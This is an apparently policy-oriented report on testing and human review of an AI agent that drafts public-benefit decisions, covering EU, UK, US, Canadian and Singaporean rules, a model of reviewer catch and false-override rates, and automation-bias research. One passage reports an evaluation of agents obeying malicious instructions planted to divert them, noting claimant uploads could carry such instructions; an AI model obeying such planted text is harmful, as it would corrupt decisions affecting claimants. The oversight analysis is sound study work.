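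A small deployment stage can miss rare harm, just as a small test can. If the agent wrongly stops one payment in every 10,000 claims, a stage that covers 5 percent of a year's claims has only about a 40 percent chance of including such an error. The agency therefore has to keep monitoring the agent after the last stage, and return to an earlier stage when the supplier changes the model or its scaffold.

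## What laws and government rules require

Laws and government rules may require an agency to test its agent and appoint people to oversee it, whether or not the agency expects either safeguard to work. Two European Union laws matter for the invented agency. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems much as safety law regulates machinery, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over automated decisions about them. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then loosened the rules on such decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

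The main American and Canadian rules are instructions to federal agencies. The White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025, and Canada has had a Directive on Automated Decision-Making since 2019. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary and is the only one of the six written specifically for agents.

| Instrument | Testing before use | What the person must be able to do |
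|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The supplier tests against measures and thresholds it set beforehand | Understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The article has no testing rule | Really influence the decision; a token signature does not count |
| UK Act of 2025 | Its rules on automated decisions include no testing rule | Take a meaningful part in the decision |
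| US memorandum M-25-21, high-impact AI | The agency tests for expected real-world results and writes an impact assessment | Intervene, after suitable training |
| Canadian directive | The department tests for bias and writes an impact assessment | Make the final decision, if the impact is high or very high |
| Singapore's framework | The organisation tests how the agent does its tasks, follows policy and uses tools | Approve the agent's actions at set checkpoints |

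None of the six sets a maximum error rate or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch and correct. An agency whose agent errs in 10 percent of claims, and whose officers catch a third of those errors, would not violate any numerical limit.

### Testing and oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Essential Services*, these include systems that decide whether somebody gets or keeps a public benefit, because such decisions can affect a person's livelihood and fundamental rights. The Commission excludes software that only pre-fills an application or chooses which office should assess it.

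The Act exempts systems from the high-risk category if they perform a "preparatory task" for an assessment, unless they profile people, according to the copy of the law in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*. This exemption seems unlikely to cover the agent in the example, even if its supplier argues that it "only drafts", because the agent makes the assessment itself when it compares the woman's wages with the income limit and writes the refusal. The Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026 and has until August 2027 to finish them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

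The Act divides duties between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 9*, the provider must test a high-risk system before it goes on the market or into service, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Because these must be set in advance, the provider cannot run the test, find errors in 12 percent of claims and then declare 12 percent acceptable. But the provider chooses the threshold, which only has to suit the system's purpose and leave a remaining risk that the provider judges acceptable. The article prescribes no sample size, so a test that finds no errors in 50 claims might satisfy it, even though that result is compatible with an error rate of up to 6 percent.

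The European Commission's text of *Article 26* lists what the agency must do. It has to follow the supplier's instructions, make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative, monitor the system, and suspend it if it appears to endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also tell claimants that it uses the system. The list does not include measuring the error rate before launch. A public body must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first use, and the law firm Taylor Wessing notes that this assessment must describe the human oversight.

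The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires that the person who oversees the system be able to understand what it can and cannot do, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires the agency to choose people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These articles do not require a person to approve every output. The Act requires such approval only for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border authorities. An agency could therefore let its agent decide benefit claims while an official watches a monitor, and still comply with Article 14, if that oversight suited the risk. An agency might also comply if it had five officers approve every draft, with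 under five minutes for each. Neither article mentions time, and a court would have to decide whether "necessary support" includes enough time to open the wage register.

The duty concerning automation bias is especially hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act puts the duty mainly on providers and so neglects design and context as causes of the bias. In the benefits example, the supplier can add a warning to the screen, but the agency sets the officers' daily quota. An inspector could easily confirm that the warning exists, but it would be much harder to establish whether an officer was "aware" of her bias at a particular time.

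The EU has postponed all these duties, which were due to apply in August 2026, partly because the technical standards were taking longer to write than planned. Under amendments adopted in June 2026, they will apply to benefit systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the amendments also weakened a duty that already applied. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they must support the development of that knowledge without having to guarantee any particular level.

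According to the text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act generally covers a high-risk system in service before the new date only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of such systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. If the invented agency launches its agent in 2027 and does not change the design, it could run the agent for about three years before these duties apply.

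### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An agency can avoid the restriction by involving a person, so how much the restriction protects people depends on how much that person has to do.

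European data protection authorities have said that human review must be more than a token gesture, and the UK's Information Commissioner has said it must be more than a rubber stamp. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

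If the invented agency's officers sign almost everything, a claimant could argue that the agent's draft is the real decision. A court might not extend the judgment that far. SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, and the court worried that the woman could not get an explanation from either. That worry is weaker when one agency both runs the agent and signs the letter. Still, the ruling makes it risky to rely on a signature alone.

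The UK's 2025 Act writes the standard into law by defining a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The Act also relaxes the restrictions on these decisions, so organisations may generally make significant decisions by machine if they do not use sensitive data, such as health records. They must still inform the person, let her make her case, and provide human intervention if she asks. A disability claim would usually involve health data, so the stricter rules would still cover it.

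How often a person disagrees with the machine is a poor measure of human involvement, though regulators have sometimes suggested using it. If 1 percent of drafts are wrong, a perfect officer agrees with the agent 99 percent of the time, and an officer who reads nothing agrees 100 percent of the time. An officer who changes 10 percent of the drafts looks more independent than either, but at least nine in ten of her changes are to drafts that were correct. An inspector can't learn much from the rate of disagreement without knowing which drafts were wrong.

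### Government rules outside Europe

The American memorandum, M-25-21, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Unlike the GDPR's category, this one can include systems whose output a person approves, so adding human approval does not remove the testing requirement. The memorandum told federal agencies to test such systems before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world results, monitor them afterwards, and give people a way to appeal. It gave agencies a year to comply and let their chief AI officers waive requirements in writing. It did not bind state governments, which run unemployment insurance and food assistance, so Nevada's referees and Michigan's caseworkers fall outside it.

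Canada requires more human involvement in a government department's automated decisions when the stakes are higher. The department fills in a questionnaire that rates its system at one of four impact levels. At the two lower levels, the system may make decisions without human involvement. At the two higher levels, people must intervene at specific points in the process, and a person must make the final decision. This puts staff where mistakes do the most damage, but it relies on departments to rate their own systems accurately.

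Singapore's framework advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and permissions first, and then to require approval at significant points, such as before an irreversible action. For the benefits agency, that might mean having a person approve every decision to stop a payment, but only a sample of the letters that ask for a missing form. The framework also recommends regular checks that human oversight is still effective, which is closer to a test of whether approval works than anything in the other five instruments. The framework is guidance, so organisations are not legally required to follow it.

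### Green's case against human oversight rules

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts on algorithms in government. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does, and twelve of those explicitly let people request a human review afterwards. Fourteen emphasise that officials must keep their discretion. Seven require "meaningful" human input, but none of the seven defines it precisely. These counts can't be generalised to laws worldwide, because Green searched for documents rather than drawing a sample, and ten of the 41 concern American risk scores for criminal justice and child welfare.

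Green first objects that people cannot do what these policies ask. For review to be meaningful, policymakers expect reviewers to be able to overrule the system, understand it, and weigh all the relevant information themselves. Green cites experiments in which people overruled algorithms at the wrong times, trusted wrong advice more when it came with an explanation, and remained prone to automation bias after training. The task is also difficult because agencies often adopt an algorithm that predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to detect its mistakes.

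That difficulty is greatest for predictions, such as the chance that a defendant will be arrested again, because the reviewer has no correct answer to consult. It is smaller for an income-tested benefit, because an officer who opens the wage register can see that the dates of birth differ, even if the agent is more accurate than she is on average. Green's objection therefore applies less directly to claims with a checkable answer, if the officer has time to check them.

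The second objection is that requiring oversight can make things worse by making a faulty system look safe. Green's example is *Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's supreme court considered whether judges could use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing. The court doubted the score's accuracy and fairness, but allowed it on condition that judges used their discretion. It upheld the sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so it is useless if it isn't allowed to change any.

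Oversight rules also shift blame from the people who supply or choose a system to the people who use it. When a facial recognition system led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the companies behind it blamed the investigators, and the police chief said that the technology had not failed. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and the department's leaders had decided to use it. In the invented agency, the officer who signs the letter with the wrong woman's wages could likewise be blamed without having chosen the supplier, the test or the five-minute limit.

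Green would put the burden on the agency, which would have to publish a written justification before adopting an algorithm. The justification would address whether an algorithm belongs in the decision at all, given how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much discretion the decision needs. It would also address whether evidence shows that people can oversee the algorithm as planned and that it improves their decisions. The agency would first run experiments, with ordinary people and then with its own staff, and would keep monitoring after launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the justification. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council similarly votes on each department's proposal to use surveillance technology.

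Green's scheme would not always lead to more human involvement in benefits decisions. Comparing earnings with an income limit takes little discretion, so the scheme would let a trustworthy system do most of that work, and Green warns that too much human involvement could make such decisions worse. Deciding whether a claimant had a good reason for missing a deadline takes judgement, so he would keep those decisions primarily or entirely human unless rigorous evidence showed that the algorithm helped. An agency that has its officers approve all 100,000 drafts treats both kinds of decision the same way.

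Where the evidence is missing, Green would leave the decision with people. That does harm if the office makes many mistakes. Suppose officers err in 12 percent of claims alone and in 7 percent with the agent. Each year of delay means 5,000 extra wrong decisions. But the agency can only learn those two numbers by running the kind of study that Green demands. A shadow trial would measure the officers' own error rate and the agent's, and an experiment in which officers review drafts containing known errors would measure the share they catch. Officers may check more carefully when they know they are being measured, so the agency would also have to plant some errors later, without warning, and intercept them before they reached a claimant.

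### Reasons for a human decision other than accuracy

A government might want a person to make a decision even if she adds no accuracy, because somebody has to answer for it. A claimant may also be entitled to a hearing before someone who can be persuaded and can recognise circumstances that the rule-makers did not foresee. Many people also find it degrading to have a machine judge them. Green accepts much of this and cites the philosophical argument that individual justice requires human judgement wherever a decision involves ethics or context, but he also cites doubts about a general right to a human decision.

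This reply weakens the first objection when a rule's purpose is to give the claimant a hearing. It doesn't answer the objection to Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires oversight in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If overseers can't notice the errors that create those risks, the rule doesn't achieve its purpose.

The second objection still holds, because having a person in a symbolic role is no reason to accept a less accurate system. An agency that values the officer's signature for its own sake should set its limit on the agent's errors as if nobody were checking the agent's work.

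Approving drafts also doesn't provide most of these other benefits. An officer who spends five minutes on a letter has not heard the claimant. To give the claimant a hearing, the agency would have to let her speak to someone with the power and time to reopen the file, ideally before the agency stops a payment. A right to ask for review afterwards helps only those who know about it and can wait. The officer can be accountable only for what she could have checked, and the people who bought the system and set the workload should be accountable for the rest.

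Green also argues that some systems, such as police facial recognition, would be unjust even if they made no errors, and that reliable reviewers would only make them harder to oppose. Better oversight would not answer this objection. It has less force for a benefits agency, which has to decide somehow who qualifies, but it would apply to an AI agent that searched claimants' private messages for signs of undeclared work.

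### Who checks the systems

Rules like these depend on outside enforcement. EU countries had until August 2025 to appoint authorities to supervise AI systems on the market. A year later, only a limited number had notified the Commission of their official contact points, among them Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The Commission's AI Office now supervises systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group made both the system and the model. In Europe, a tool like the one Google runs for Nevada would probably come under the AI Office if Google had built it on its own model.

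The best-known public evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, test advanced models but do not regulate them. The American body began as the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and left its main tasks largely unchanged, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

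By November 2026 CAISSI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Two anonymous former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* cites unnamed sources who say that officials, including the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing while the government carried out a new executive order. The sources add that the centre was still testing models internally, which would mean the government has test results that a state benefits agency cannot read.

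The centre's earlier evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, in 2025, shows what is lost. It tested how often agents obeyed malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to obey as agents built on leading American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. This comparison is useful to an agency whose claimants upload documents, because any document could contain such instructions. The agency would also need the underlying rates, because 12 times a tiny risk may still be small. The announcement quoted the Commerce Secretary as saying that "American AI dominates", and this apparent interest in the result is a good reason to publish the full method along with the conclusion.

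Private evaluators partly fill the gap. Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted using independent firms to examine their safety practices, but the companies can limit what those firms see or stop using them, according to the longer version of the AP story on HeadTopics. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to ensure that such access produces useful results. To produce evidence, an evaluator with access must also define failure in advance, run enough trials, and be free to publish a bad result.

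There is also no standard way to test how safely agents act in real settings, as Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on the study of airline-task logs, told AP. A law that requires testing before use therefore lets a supplier choose a weak test.

The law sets out what an agency owes its claimants, but an agency can have a completed impact assessment, trained officers and a stop button, and still send out thousands of wrong decisions. Someone has to examine how long officers keep a draft open, whether they consult the wage register, and how many known errors they correct to find out whether they do the checking the law depends on. The AI Act will require agencies to keep the agent's logs for at least six months. Those logs will show which records the agent opened, but whether they also show which ones the officer opened depends on how the agency has built its case system.

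## How much a reviewer can add

An officer who reviews an agent's drafts can put wrong ones right, but she can also change correct ones into wrong ones. The catch rate, d, is the share of wrong drafts that she detects and corrects. The false override rate, f, is the share of correct drafts that she spoils. If the agent's error rate is e, then

error rate after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Here e(1 − d) is the share of drafts with an agent error the reviewer misses, and (1 − e)f is the share with an error she adds. Suppose officers at the invented agency review 10,000 drafts, about five weeks' work, catching 40 percent of the wrong ones and spoiling 2 percent of the correct ones.

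| Agent's error rate | Wrong before review | Caught | Spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 400 | 180 | 780 |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 190 | 490 |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 198 | 258 |

Review reduces the number of errors only if officers catch more than they add, so e × d must be greater than (1 − e) × f. Solving for e gives

e > f/(d + f)

With these officers, the break-even point is an agent error rate of 0.02/0.42, or about 4.8 percent. If the agent's error rate is 10 percent, their review removes a net 220 errors and leaves 780. If it is 1 percent, officers working in the same way add a net 158 errors and leave 258. The better agent is still worth having, but the agency would have only 100 errors if nobody reviewed that agent's drafts.

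Review cannot lower accuracy if reviewers never spoil correct output. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), a theoretical paper on paying people to check AI output, makes this assumption. It gives the accuracy after review as 1 − p(1 − q), where p is the AI's error rate and q is the catch rate, which is the formula above with f set to zero.

Real reviewers do reject correct output. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 doctors and final-year medical students classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's advice. When the AI was right 90 percent of the time, the participants were right only about 81 percent of the time. They must have rejected roughly 10 to 21 percent of its correct answers, depending on how many of its errors they caught. When the researchers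 lowered the AI's accuracy to 60 percent or less, the participants did better than the AI, as expected from the formula. They still did worse than participants who had not yet seen the advice, so an agency should compare reviewed drafts with its officers' unaided work as well as with the agent's. The study was small, with ten recordings at each level of reliability.

The share of drafts that officers accept is already a poor measure of their involvement, and it can't be used to calculate d or f either. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which people follow two thirds of the advice of an AI that is right two thirds of the time. Their own accuracy can be anywhere from a third to 100 percent, depending on which advice they follow.

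### Noticing errors and being inclined to object

The break-even calculation treats d and f as fixed, but an officer who knows that the agent has improved may object less readily. This change can be described with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study judgements from uncertain evidence. Each draft gives the officer some impression that something is wrong, and she objects when that impression is strong enough to pass a threshold. Wrong drafts give a stronger impression on average, but a correct letter about an unusual case can look suspicious and a wrong one can look fine.

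Her performance therefore depends on how well she can tell wrong drafts from correct ones and on how readily she objects. In the simplest version of the theory, both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width, and the distance between their centres is

distance = z(d) − z(f)

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. For a catch rate of 40 percent and a false override rate of 2 percent, this is −0.25 − (−2.05), or 1.8. If the officer lowers her threshold, d and f both rise and the distance stays the same. The table shows the wrong drafts left out of 10,000 for three officers who are equally good at telling drafts apart.

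| Readiness to object | d | f | 100 wrong at first | 500 wrong | 1,000 wrong | 3,000 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 22% | 0.5% | 128 | 438 | 825 | 2,375 |
| Medium | 40% | 2% | 258 | 490 | 780 | 1,940 |
| High | 70% | 10% | 1,020 | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,600 |

A manager who tells officers to be more critical may only move them down this table, which helps with a poor agent but does a great deal of damage with a good one. If the officer instead set her threshold perfectly for each error rate, she would never do harm on average. But a reviewer of her ability can add almost nothing to a very good agent. When 100 of 10,000 drafts are wrong, the best threshold has her object to about one draft in 1,300, which reduces the errors from 100 to 98.

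To raise d without raising f, the agency has to give officers better evidence. If the screen showed the claimant's date of birth beside the one in the wage register, the distance might grow from 1.8 to 3. At the same false override rate, officers would then catch 83 percent of the errors, and review would reduce 500 wrong drafts to 275 wrong decisions instead of 490.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose this theory as a way to study people who oversee AI. They extend it to unfair outputs, which overseers can detect only after someone has chosen a standard of fairness. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, also treat monitoring as signal detection, and say that overseers must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. The officer who approves the letter with the wrong woman's wages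 lacks that information if she never sees the register, and extra training in reading letters would not help her.

### Unequal costs, limited time and shared blind spots

The formula counts every error equally. If an agent error that gets through does five times as much harm as a draft that an officer spoils, break-even falls to f/(5d + f), or about 1 percent, so review is worthwhile even for an agent that makes far fewer errors. If a spoiled draft instead does five times as much harm as a missed error, perhaps because officers tend to turn approvals into refusals, break-even rises to 20 percent.

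The average catch rate can also hide which errors officers catch. If 100 of the 500 wrong drafts contain serious errors, and officers catch 10 of those and 190 of the 400 with minor errors, d is still 40 percent. An agency that reports only the overall rate would not see that officers missed 90 percent of the serious errors.

Catching errors takes time, and the returns diminish. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows a curve from search theory:

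catch rate = 1 − exp(−t/κ)

where t is the time spent checking and κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If five minutes yield a catch rate of 40 percent, ten minutes yield 64 percent and fifteen yield 78 percent.

Officers can therefore reduce the number of wrong drafts by spending more of their time on doubtful ones, provided their doubts are justified. Suppose they spend fifteen minutes on each of 2,000 doubtful drafts and two and a half on each of the other 8,000, for the same total time as five minutes each. If the doubtful drafts contain 300 of the 500 errors, officers catch 280 errors instead of 200, and 410 wrong drafts remain after review instead of 490. If the doubtful drafts contain only their proportional share of 100 errors, officers catch 169 and 521 wrong drafts remain, which is more than the 490 with equal time per draft or the 500 with no review.

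In Lijo's model, the reviewer never spoils a correct draft, but checking takes time, so it isn't worthwhile when errors are rare enough. When an error takes five minutes to find, ten to repair and 600 to sort out if it gets through, checking is worthwhile only above an error rate of about 0.85 percent. Above that rate, a reviewer who knows the true error rate and minimises total time lets through the same 0.85 percent however good the agent is, because she checks less as it improves. She does worse if she overrates the agent. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs with nine figures each. When he told the reviewer that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment included no people, but it suggests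 a risk in telling officers the supplier's benchmark score.

A more serious problem arises when the agent and the officer fail on the same cases. Suppose half of the 500 errors are visible in the letter, and officers catch 70 percent of those. The other half are in records the letter does not show, and officers catch 10 percent of those, so the overall catch rate is again 40 percent. The supplier then fixes all the visible errors, which leaves 250. The formula with the old catch rate predicts 345 wrong drafts after review, but the actual number is 420 because officers now catch only 10 percent of errors. Their break-even point has risen from 4.8 to almost 17 percent.

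Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, even if those errors are no harder to see. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research in which human inspectors missed a disproportionate share of rare targets. Paying reviewers for results doesn't easily solve this. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proves that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final output, the cost of keeping reviewers at work grows without limit as the AI improves, because a reviewer who does nothing already earns almost the full amount.

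Adding a second officer helps less than one might expect. At an agent error rate of 10 percent, one officer leaves 780 wrong drafts. A second with the same d and f, whose mistakes are independent of the first's, reduces that to 652. More officers would bring the number closer to 476 but never below it, because at that break-even point an officer adds as many errors as she removes.

Two officers in the same agency are unlikely to be independent, since both read the same letter. If half of the agent's errors are again hidden in the records, the first officer removes most of the visible ones, and the second catches only a quarter of the agent's errors that remain. The second officer then reduces the number of wrong drafts from 780 to about 742, a gain of 38 instead of 128. Each officer may also check less because the other is there, a risk psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Gaube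 and colleagues identified this risk when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers.

### Sending only the doubtful drafts to an officer

If review adds errors to drafts that are probably correct, the agency can use selective review, in which officers see only the other drafts. Suppose the agent reports its confidence in each draft, and the 2,000 drafts with the lowest confidence contain 300 of the 500 errors. Officers with the original d and f review only those 2,000. They catch 120 of the 300 errors and spoil 34 correct drafts. Including the 200 errors in the unreviewed drafts, 414 errors remain. Reviewing all 10,000 drafts leaves 490 errors and takes five times as long.

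Selective review works only if the agent is less confident in its wrong drafts than in its correct ones. If its confidence is unrelated to its errors, the 2,000 drafts contain only 100 errors, and selective review leaves 498. Rabanser and colleagues found uneven progress in this ability. They measure it as the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent was more confident about the success, so guessing scores one half. The agency also needs a threshold for review. If d and f are constant and costs are equal, it should send a draft to an officer when the chance of an error exceeds the break-even point of 4.8 percent. It can apply this threshold only if the agent's confidence is also well calibrated.

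The right threshold for sending an action to a reviewer also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, scored 125 actions of coding agents for risk, many of them deliberately difficult, and varied the score above which an action went to a person. Allowing an action that should have been blocked carried a penalty of 50 points, and an unnecessary request for approval carried a penalty of one. Under those weights, the policy with the lowest total penalty sent almost everything to a person, because a threshold that stopped every dangerous action also stopped nearly every safe one. Turan chose the weights and labelled the actions himself, and notes that a less extreme ratio would give a different answer.

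Drafts that are hard for an agent may also be hard for people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gave people the 122 questions on which a model was least confident, along with the model's two most likely answers. Seeing those answers raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points where the model was right, but by only 5 points where it was wrong, a gain that could have been chance. If the agency's officers catch only 20 percent of the errors in the doubtful drafts, selective review leaves 474 wrong drafts instead of 414.

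Officers could receive a pointer to the likely error instead of a confidence score. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated both approaches with federal audit records from American food assistance. A risk score ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error, but the reviewer still has to find it. An AI flag points to a specific discrepancy, such as a payslip that doesn't match the wage a caseworker entered. In the simulation, review guided by risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as review guided by both scores and flags.

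The simulation assumes much of that advantage. A reviewer needs five minutes to check a flag and corrects a real error 80 percent of the time, but needs ten minutes to search one part of a file and succeeds half the time. She also dismisses all false flags, so f is zero. Chohlas-Wood varied the times and success rates and found that the advantage largely held. But the simulation also assumes that AI can find 80 percent of the visible errors, which no state has yet shown. And a flag can't reveal wages from a job that the applicant never mentioned, because nothing in the file contradicts the applicant's account.

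### Why approved drafts need a second look

An agency can't read d or f from its own records. Suppose officers change 390 of 10,000 drafts and approve 9,610. The records don't show how many of the changes were improvements or which approved drafts contain errors. To find out, the agency needs experienced colleagues to re-examine the changed drafts and a random sample of the approved ones, without being told what the agent or the officer decided.

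Suppose they find that 200 of the changes corrected an error and 190 spoiled a correct draft. They then re-examine 600 approved drafts and find 19 wrong, which implies about 304 missed errors among all 9,610. The catch rate, d, is therefore about 200/504, or 40 percent, and the false override rate is about 2 percent. Because the sample contains only 19 errors, the 95 percent interval for d is wide, at roughly 30 to 50 percent. Under selective review, the agency also has to sample the drafts that no officer saw. Otherwise it will not discover errors that the agent makes with high confidence, such as errors about claimants who share a name.

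Planting known errors measures d with less work, but only for the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. Published rates from other settings may also measure something slightly different. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), for example, calculates how often people adopt an AI's wrong answer using only cases in which they first disagreed with it. That leaves out the errors that the person and the AI both made, which an agency most needs to count.

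A reviewer who only re-reads a file will not find an error that left no trace in it. The American food-assistance programme has a better procedure, which produced the records that Chohlas-Wood used. Each month, states draw a random sample of households, and auditors re-examine the files, interview the recipients again and collect new information about their circumstances. This is expensive, but it can uncover facts missing from the file, such as an undisclosed job.

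The formula only counts right and wrong drafts, so it holds wherever every draft is one or the other. It proves that a catch rate alone cannot show whether review helps, since officers who catch 40 percent of errors are useful with one agent and harmful with another. The formula does not supply realistic values for d and f, and the 40 and 2 percent used here are invented. An agency has to measure the real values by observing its own officers, and measure them again whenever the supplier changes the agent, because the new errors may be easier or harder to see.

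## Experiments on people who check machine advice

The invented agency's officers catch 40 percent of wrong drafts and spoil 2 percent of correct ones. Experiments with real people suggest that 40 percent is plausible and that 2 percent may be too low, at least for tasks where the right answer is hard to look up. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1940s, mostly with systems much simpler than an AI agent. Researchers have replicated only some of the findings with language models.

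### Automation bias, anchoring and lapses of attention

The best-known demonstration of automation bias is a flight simulation that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick describe in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students watched a set of gauges and responded to events, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid responded to 59 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it responded to 97 percent of the same events. The aid also recommended some wrong actions, and students followed about 65 percent of these recommendations even though the gauges contradicted them. The researchers concluded, in a passage that *Black Box Warning* quotes, that automated cues make people less likely to "seek out other diagnostic information".

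*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that researchers call the first kind of mistake an error of omission and the second an error of commission. An officer makes an error of omission if the draft leaves out a claimant's second job and she doesn't look for one. She makes an error of commission if she signs a refusal even though the register entry on her screen shows someone else's date of birth. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review that found people skip such checks most often when they have a lot else to attend to, which is a bad sign for an office that allows five minutes a draft.

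Anchoring is the tendency to make estimates close to a number one has already seen, and it doesn't require trust in the source. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25 percent after a 10 and 45 percent after a 65. An officer who reads a monthly income of 1,900 in the draft before adding up the payslips herself may well stop looking for more once her total gets close to 1,900.

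Attention also fades over time. In *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948), Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved one step a second and report its rare jumps of two steps. They missed about 15 percent of the jumps in the first half hour and about a quarter after that. Reading letters is less monotonous than watching a pointer, so officers may stay attentive longer, but at five minutes per draft they would check only six drafts in half an hour.

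People also miss things more often when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. Follow-up experiments showed that volunteers missed more because they were more ready to say "nothing there", while their ability to tell pictures with tools from pictures without them hardly changed.

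Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants, describes several of these problems together. Designers automate a process because the machine controls it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the machine is working. The operator has to take over when something unusual happens, which is when the job is hardest. But skills fade without use, and an operator who has only watched for months has had no practice. That operator may also lack an up-to-date picture of the process, because people build that picture by controlling it. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems, which need a person least often, may need the most spending on operator training.

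This argument rests on industrial experience rather than measurement, but it applies easily to the agency. After two years of signing drafts, an officer might meet a claimant whose circumstances the agent has never handled, and would have to work out the entitlement herself. A colleague who joined after the agent was introduced would never have learned how. Experiments that last an hour cannot test any of this.

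### People with AI compared with either alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. It pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The pooled effects below are in standard deviations, so +0.64 means the average result was 0.64 standard deviations better than the comparison.

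| Result of people with AI | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, in tasks that ask for a decision | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, in tasks that ask for new content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

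People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. In creative tasks the combination did better than either alone, though with only 34 results the gain could be chance. Officers who write letters with an AI's help are doing something like a creative task, but accepting or rejecting a finished draft is a decision, the kind of task in which combinations did worst.

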